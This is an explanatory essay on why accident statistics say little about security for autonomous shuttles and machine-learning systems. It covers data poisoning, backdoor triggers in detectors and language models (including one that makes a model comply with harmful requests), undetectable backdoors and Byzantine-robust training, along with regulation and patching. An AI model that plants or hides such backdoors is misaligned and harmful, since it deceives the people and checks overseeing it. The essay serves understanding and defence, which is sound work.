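Suppose a capable attacker targets the town's shuttles once in 20 years and succeeds half the time, which gives 0.025 successful attacks a year. Twenty shuttles running twelve hours a day accumulate 87,600 hours a year, so an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about 0.00009 accidents a year. Successful attacks would be nearly 300 times as frequent as accidents, even though attempts are rare.

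The objection is therefore right that the rate of attacks can be estimated, and an operator needs such an estimate to decide how much to spend on security. But tests of accidental failure provide neither of the two numbers in the estimate, and both could change suddenly if somebody published a working attack method.

Littlewood and colleagues recognised much of this difficulty. They expected that security would never have a fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones. An attacker's chance of success falls over time if they try their best ideas first and rises if they learn from failure. The two effects might roughly cancel, but only data could show whether they do. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment to begin collecting such data.

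Littlewood and colleagues suggested starting with systems that need only modest security, since these are breached often enough to study. They said they were far from a theory that could assign a number to a particular system's security. Rare but catastrophic attacks are the hardest case because, like rare accidents, they happen too seldom to measure well.

### Cheaper ways to cause harm

Most attackers do not need to study a neural network. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. Gilmer and colleagues criticise research on invisible changes to images for seldom describing a real attacker who would need them. In one of their examples, people who illegally stream a boxing match get past automatic copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, which viewers can see but do not mind.

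Gilmer and colleagues therefore classify attackers by what they can do. Some must make changes that nobody could detect. Others must preserve some content, such as the boxing match, or need only produce an input that doesn't look suspicious, and some can use any input. Certificates for small pixel changes mainly address the first group, while someone who puts up a strange poster beside a shuttle route probably belongs to one of the others.

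This is a good reason to deal with simple attacks first. The shuttle's makers should consider what happens if people cover signs, block its sensors or step out in front of it to make it brake. But the accident rate is still no better a guide to attackers, because it leaves out simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

Removing a sign takes little effort, but it affects only the vehicles that pass that spot, and the attacker has to go there. A pattern that fools the network shared by a company's vehicles could work wherever the company operates, and other people could copy it from a photograph. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole fleet may therefore find the pattern worth the extra effort.

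## Tampering with training, and what security assurance adds

Someone who can tamper with the shuttle's training can create a situation that it handles badly, whereas an attacker who puts up a strange poster has to find one that already exists. Suppose a dishonest supplier of labelled images includes pictures of people standing next to a particular sticker and labels those pictures as empty road. The detector may learn to ignore anyone beside the sticker but otherwise work normally. This kind of tampering is called data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. It acts only when its trigger, in this case the sticker, is present.

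### Tests that never meet the trigger

If a language model's trigger is a particular string of ten letters, it is one of 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possible strings. Testers who tried a billion random ten-letter strings would have about one chance in 140,000 of hitting it, and a smaller chance if they used ordinary text.

A billion ordinary trials without a failure would support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per trial in ordinary use, but would provide no evidence about the backdoor.

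The other methods for finding rare failures are little better at detecting a backdoor. Importance sampling helps only if somebody already suspects what the trigger is. A novelty detector may fail to flag the sticker, because it appeared in the training data. A precise backdoor produces no near misses that could reveal it, and reviewers cannot find it by tracing the network's weights to requirements.

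### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1 percent would be about 155,000 documents of average length. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough.

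Researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

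The same pattern held when an existing model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples taught it to comply if the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still behaved normally when given a similar phrase instead of the trigger.

More complicated behaviour than gibberish may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that companies use to make a model safe. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The figure of 250 documents may not apply to a pedestrian detector, but the study gives reason to doubt that a larger data set will dilute the effect of poisoned examples.

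Defenders do have the advantage of moving second here, because they can inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspection may not help if the attacker is the company that trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company could add a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval when the applicant changes a few small details. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

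Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two kinds of backdoor can stay hidden. The first works with any classifier and relies on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody with a practical amount of computing time can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone examining the model's internals might still notice the change.

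The second kind stays hidden even from people who have the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. But the proof covers just two simple types of model built on random features, not the deep networks in a car. The guarantee of secrecy also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

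Backdoors like this also make it harder to show that a classifier is robust. If a training method has one, nobody could efficiently tell a perfectly robust classifier from a copy that the attacker can fool on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest making backdoors harmless without finding them. One option is randomised smoothing, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change to the input. The shuttle's obstacle brake also protects against a backdoor that nobody has found. It does not use the network, so it will stop for a person whom the backdoor hides.

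An attacker who can supply only labelled examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model must learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot install it through training either. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

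The defender needs examples that show which inputs set off the backdoor, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. Still, the two results together suggest that the shuttle's makers take a greater risk by buying a finished network than by buying labelled pictures and training the network themselves.

### Outvoting malicious parts

Dependability engineers have one method designed for parts that may behave maliciously. Byzantine fault tolerance, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982, lets a group of computers agree on an action even if some of them send false or contradictory messages. It assumes a limit on how many computers are faulty, but nothing about what the faulty ones do.

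Tolerating one bad computer in this way takes at least four computers in total. Suppose there are only three. A sends B an order to brake, but C reports to B that A ordered it to keep going. B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting orders or C's report is false. With a fourth computer, B has another report to compare. An attacker can still defeat the method by taking over more computers than it allows for, which may be easy if they all run the same vulnerable software.

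Large models often learn on many computers at once. Each computer uses its own data to calculate a change to the model's weights, and a server combines the proposed changes, usually by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single faulty or malicious computer can control the average. For example, if 19 computers propose changing a weight by 1 and a twentieth proposes −119, the average change is −5.

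Krum instead picks one proposal that has close neighbours. With n contributors, of whom up to f may be bad, the server adds up each proposal's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the proposal with the lowest total. Bad contributors can all send the same false value, but there are too few of them to fill the list of neighbours, so the total for that value also includes distances to honest proposals far from it.

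Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of shuttles and f is the number of bad ones, so a group of twenty can include at most eight bad shuttles. An adapted version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates any number below half, or up to nine in the same group.

The guarantee also depends on the honest proposals being similar. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, attackers can make Krum choose a change that points, on average, in the wrong direction. For another adapted version, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) limits the squared error to κ times the average squared spread of the honest proposals, where

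κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

With twenty shuttles, κ is 6.75 if two are bad and 33 if nine are bad. If all the honest proposals are identical, the error is zero.

This is a problem for safety, because shuttles that haven't been tampered with should still have different experiences. A shuttle that has just encountered a child on a skateboard for the first time may propose a change unlike any other shuttle's, and a rule that treats unusual changes as suspect may discard it.

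### Is secure training impossible?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a better voting rule cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose 18 shuttles propose −1 and two propose +1, and the server has no information about which proposals are honest except that two of the twenty may be false. If the two +1s are false, the average of the honest proposals is −1. If two of the −1s are false, it is −0.78. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

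If f of N contributors are malicious, the unavoidable error is f/(N − f) times the largest possible size of an honest proposal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect that size to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. With one malicious user in a thousand and a model of 10¹² parameters, the squared error would then be at least about 10⁶.

Spread evenly over the parameters, that number is an error of only about 0.001 in each, when honest values are around 1. But attackers would not spread the error evenly, and a backdoor may need just a small change in the right place.

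El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure if most contributors are honest and draw plenty of data from the same distribution, but they think this is unrealistic for language models, which learn from millions of people who write differently and disagree. They distinguish such text from data collected by trusted, audited sensors. A fleet of shuttles with one owner is closer to the sensor case. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) similarly assumes a limit on how much honest contributors differ, and notes that no meaningful guarantee is possible without one. The impossibility result therefore sets a minimum error that depends on how varied the data is, but it does not prove that every large model is dangerous.

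Even a successful defence of this kind would not rule out backdoors. Krum protects the overall progress of training, but a model with a backdoor can still perform very well on average.

### What security engineers do instead

Security engineers also try to control who can tamper with a system. They start with a threat analysis, in which they identify who might attack, what those people could reach and how much harm they could do. For the shuttle, the list of possible attackers would include everyone able to alter the images, the labels, the training software or the finished network.

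ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, recommends recording where models, software and data sets come from and how they were processed. It also recommends restricting access to training data, checking model files before loading them, and keeping a way to operate without AI. A file check usually compares a digital fingerprint of the model with the one its supplier published. This would detect changes made to the model on its way to the customer, but it would miss a backdoor inserted by the supplier.

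The makers can then hire specialists to attack the shuttle. If the specialists fail, the makers learn that those people did not find a way in with that budget, which is useful but does not give them a failure rate. After release, the makers watch for attacks and newly discovered weaknesses and issue patches.

ANSSI and its partners say poisoning takes significant effort, because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. The finding about 250 documents is consistent with this, since an attacker still has to get the documents into the training data and the backdoor has to survive later training.

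### What the rules require

Several standards and laws turn these steps into obligations:

| Document | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Electronics and software in road vehicles | Analyse threats, set security goals, test against them, and deal with weaknesses throughout the vehicle's life |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and elsewhere | Run a certified security management system, assess each vehicle type, monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year |
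| ED-202A / DO-326A | Certification of aircraft | Assess the safety risk from deliberate electronic interference and show that protection is adequate |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |

None of them sets a maximum rate of successful attacks. Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 can rate how feasible an attack is from the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. This resembles the proposal by Littlewood and colleagues to measure security by an attacker's effort, but the rating is a category, not a probability.

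The aviation documents leave a gap for learned components. ED-202A covers unauthorised electronic interaction, so a printed pattern held in front of a camera seems to fall outside it. The first issue of ARP6983 will not close this gap.

Article 15 is the only one of the four to name attacks on machine learning. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs, and to make systems "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article gives no numbers, and calls for the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms to machine learning research.

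Article 15 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as AI in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was missing standards. The research briefing *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

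Even in 2028, Article 15 will not apply directly to the shuttle or to airliners. Section B of Annex I lists products that have their own approval systems, including motor vehicles and aircraft. Under the amended *Article 2*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, most of the Act does not apply to AI in those products, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for each industry. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery law, with a target date of August 2028.

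### Why security evidence expires

Each hour without failure strengthens a claim that a system is safe from accidents, provided that conditions stay the same. A security claim can suddenly become false when people learn that an attack is possible, even if the system itself hasn't changed. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

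Attackers also share what they learn. Finding a weakness may take months of work and expensive equipment, but after that others need only a copy of the method. An assessment that correctly rated an attack as too difficult may therefore be wrong a few months later. This is one reason a manufacturer's certificate under UN Regulation 155 lasts at most three years and the manufacturer must keep reporting during that time.

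### Patch now or test first?

Once a weakness is public, security engineers want to patch it within days, but safety engineers want to know what else the patch changes, with good reason on both sides. The new analysis and tests can take months.

Suppose full testing of a patch takes 100 days. If attackers would succeed once every 50 days without the patch, waiting for the tests would allow two successful attacks. Releasing the patch immediately might carry a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes a collision every 20 days until the tests reveal it, which gives 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 expected collisions over the 100 days. If each successful attack also causes one collision, releasing it immediately is better. But if attackers would succeed only once in 1,000 days, waiting would lead to 0.1 expected collisions, so waiting is better. In practice, the makers would have to guess most of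 these numbers.

They can make the choice between patching and waiting easier in advance. If the shuttle's internet connection is on a separate computer from its brakes, most of the safety evidence remains valid after a patch to the connection. They can also agree with the authority beforehand on which changes need a full review. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, generally does not require medical device makers to seek new approval for routine security patches. If neither waiting nor patching is acceptable, the operator can run the shuttles more slowly or take them out of service.

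A backdoor in the network is harder to patch. The makers may have to retrain the detector on clean data and test it again, and they may not know which data are clean. The system that delivers patches is also a target, because whoever controls it can change every shuttle at once.

### One case for safety and security

Separate teams usually write the safety case and the security case, and each team may rely on assumptions that the other knows to be false. In 2013, Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud proposed "security-informed safety", in which engineers check whether each claim in an existing safety case would still hold under a deliberate attack.

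The claim that the shuttle's detector and brake rarely fail together assumes that nobody interferes with both, and nobody must have replaced the tested network if it is to be the one on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded from their early work that a significant part of a safety case would need to change, including the parts on suppliers, maintenance and threats that develop after deployment.

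Analysing safety and security together has revealed problems that one discipline alone could miss. Georg Macher and colleagues (2015) added a threat analysis to the car industry's usual hazard analysis of a battery control system, and reported about a third more hazardous situations. In 2012, Bloomfield and others examined the specifications of Europe's railway signalling system, which stops trains when safety is uncertain. They found that this response makes it difficult, though not impossible, for an attacker to cause a crash, but also lets an attacker stop trains at a chosen time and place.

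The shuttle has the same weakness. A guard that stops it whenever a scene looks unfamiliar protects pedestrians, but also lets anyone with a strange enough poster block the street. The safety team might want a lower threshold for stopping and the security team a higher one, so somebody has to weigh the two risks together.

These studies examined designs and documents, and the people who ran them had mostly developed the methods. They support the claim that joint analysis finds more problems, but they did not measure whether it leads to fewer accidents or successful attacks. A joint case is also harder to maintain, because the security part may need revising whenever someone publishes a new attack. Recording which safety claims depend on which security assumptions can help. If an attack then shows that two sensors can fail together, the operator knows at once that the collision estimate, which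 assumed they fail independently, no longer holds.
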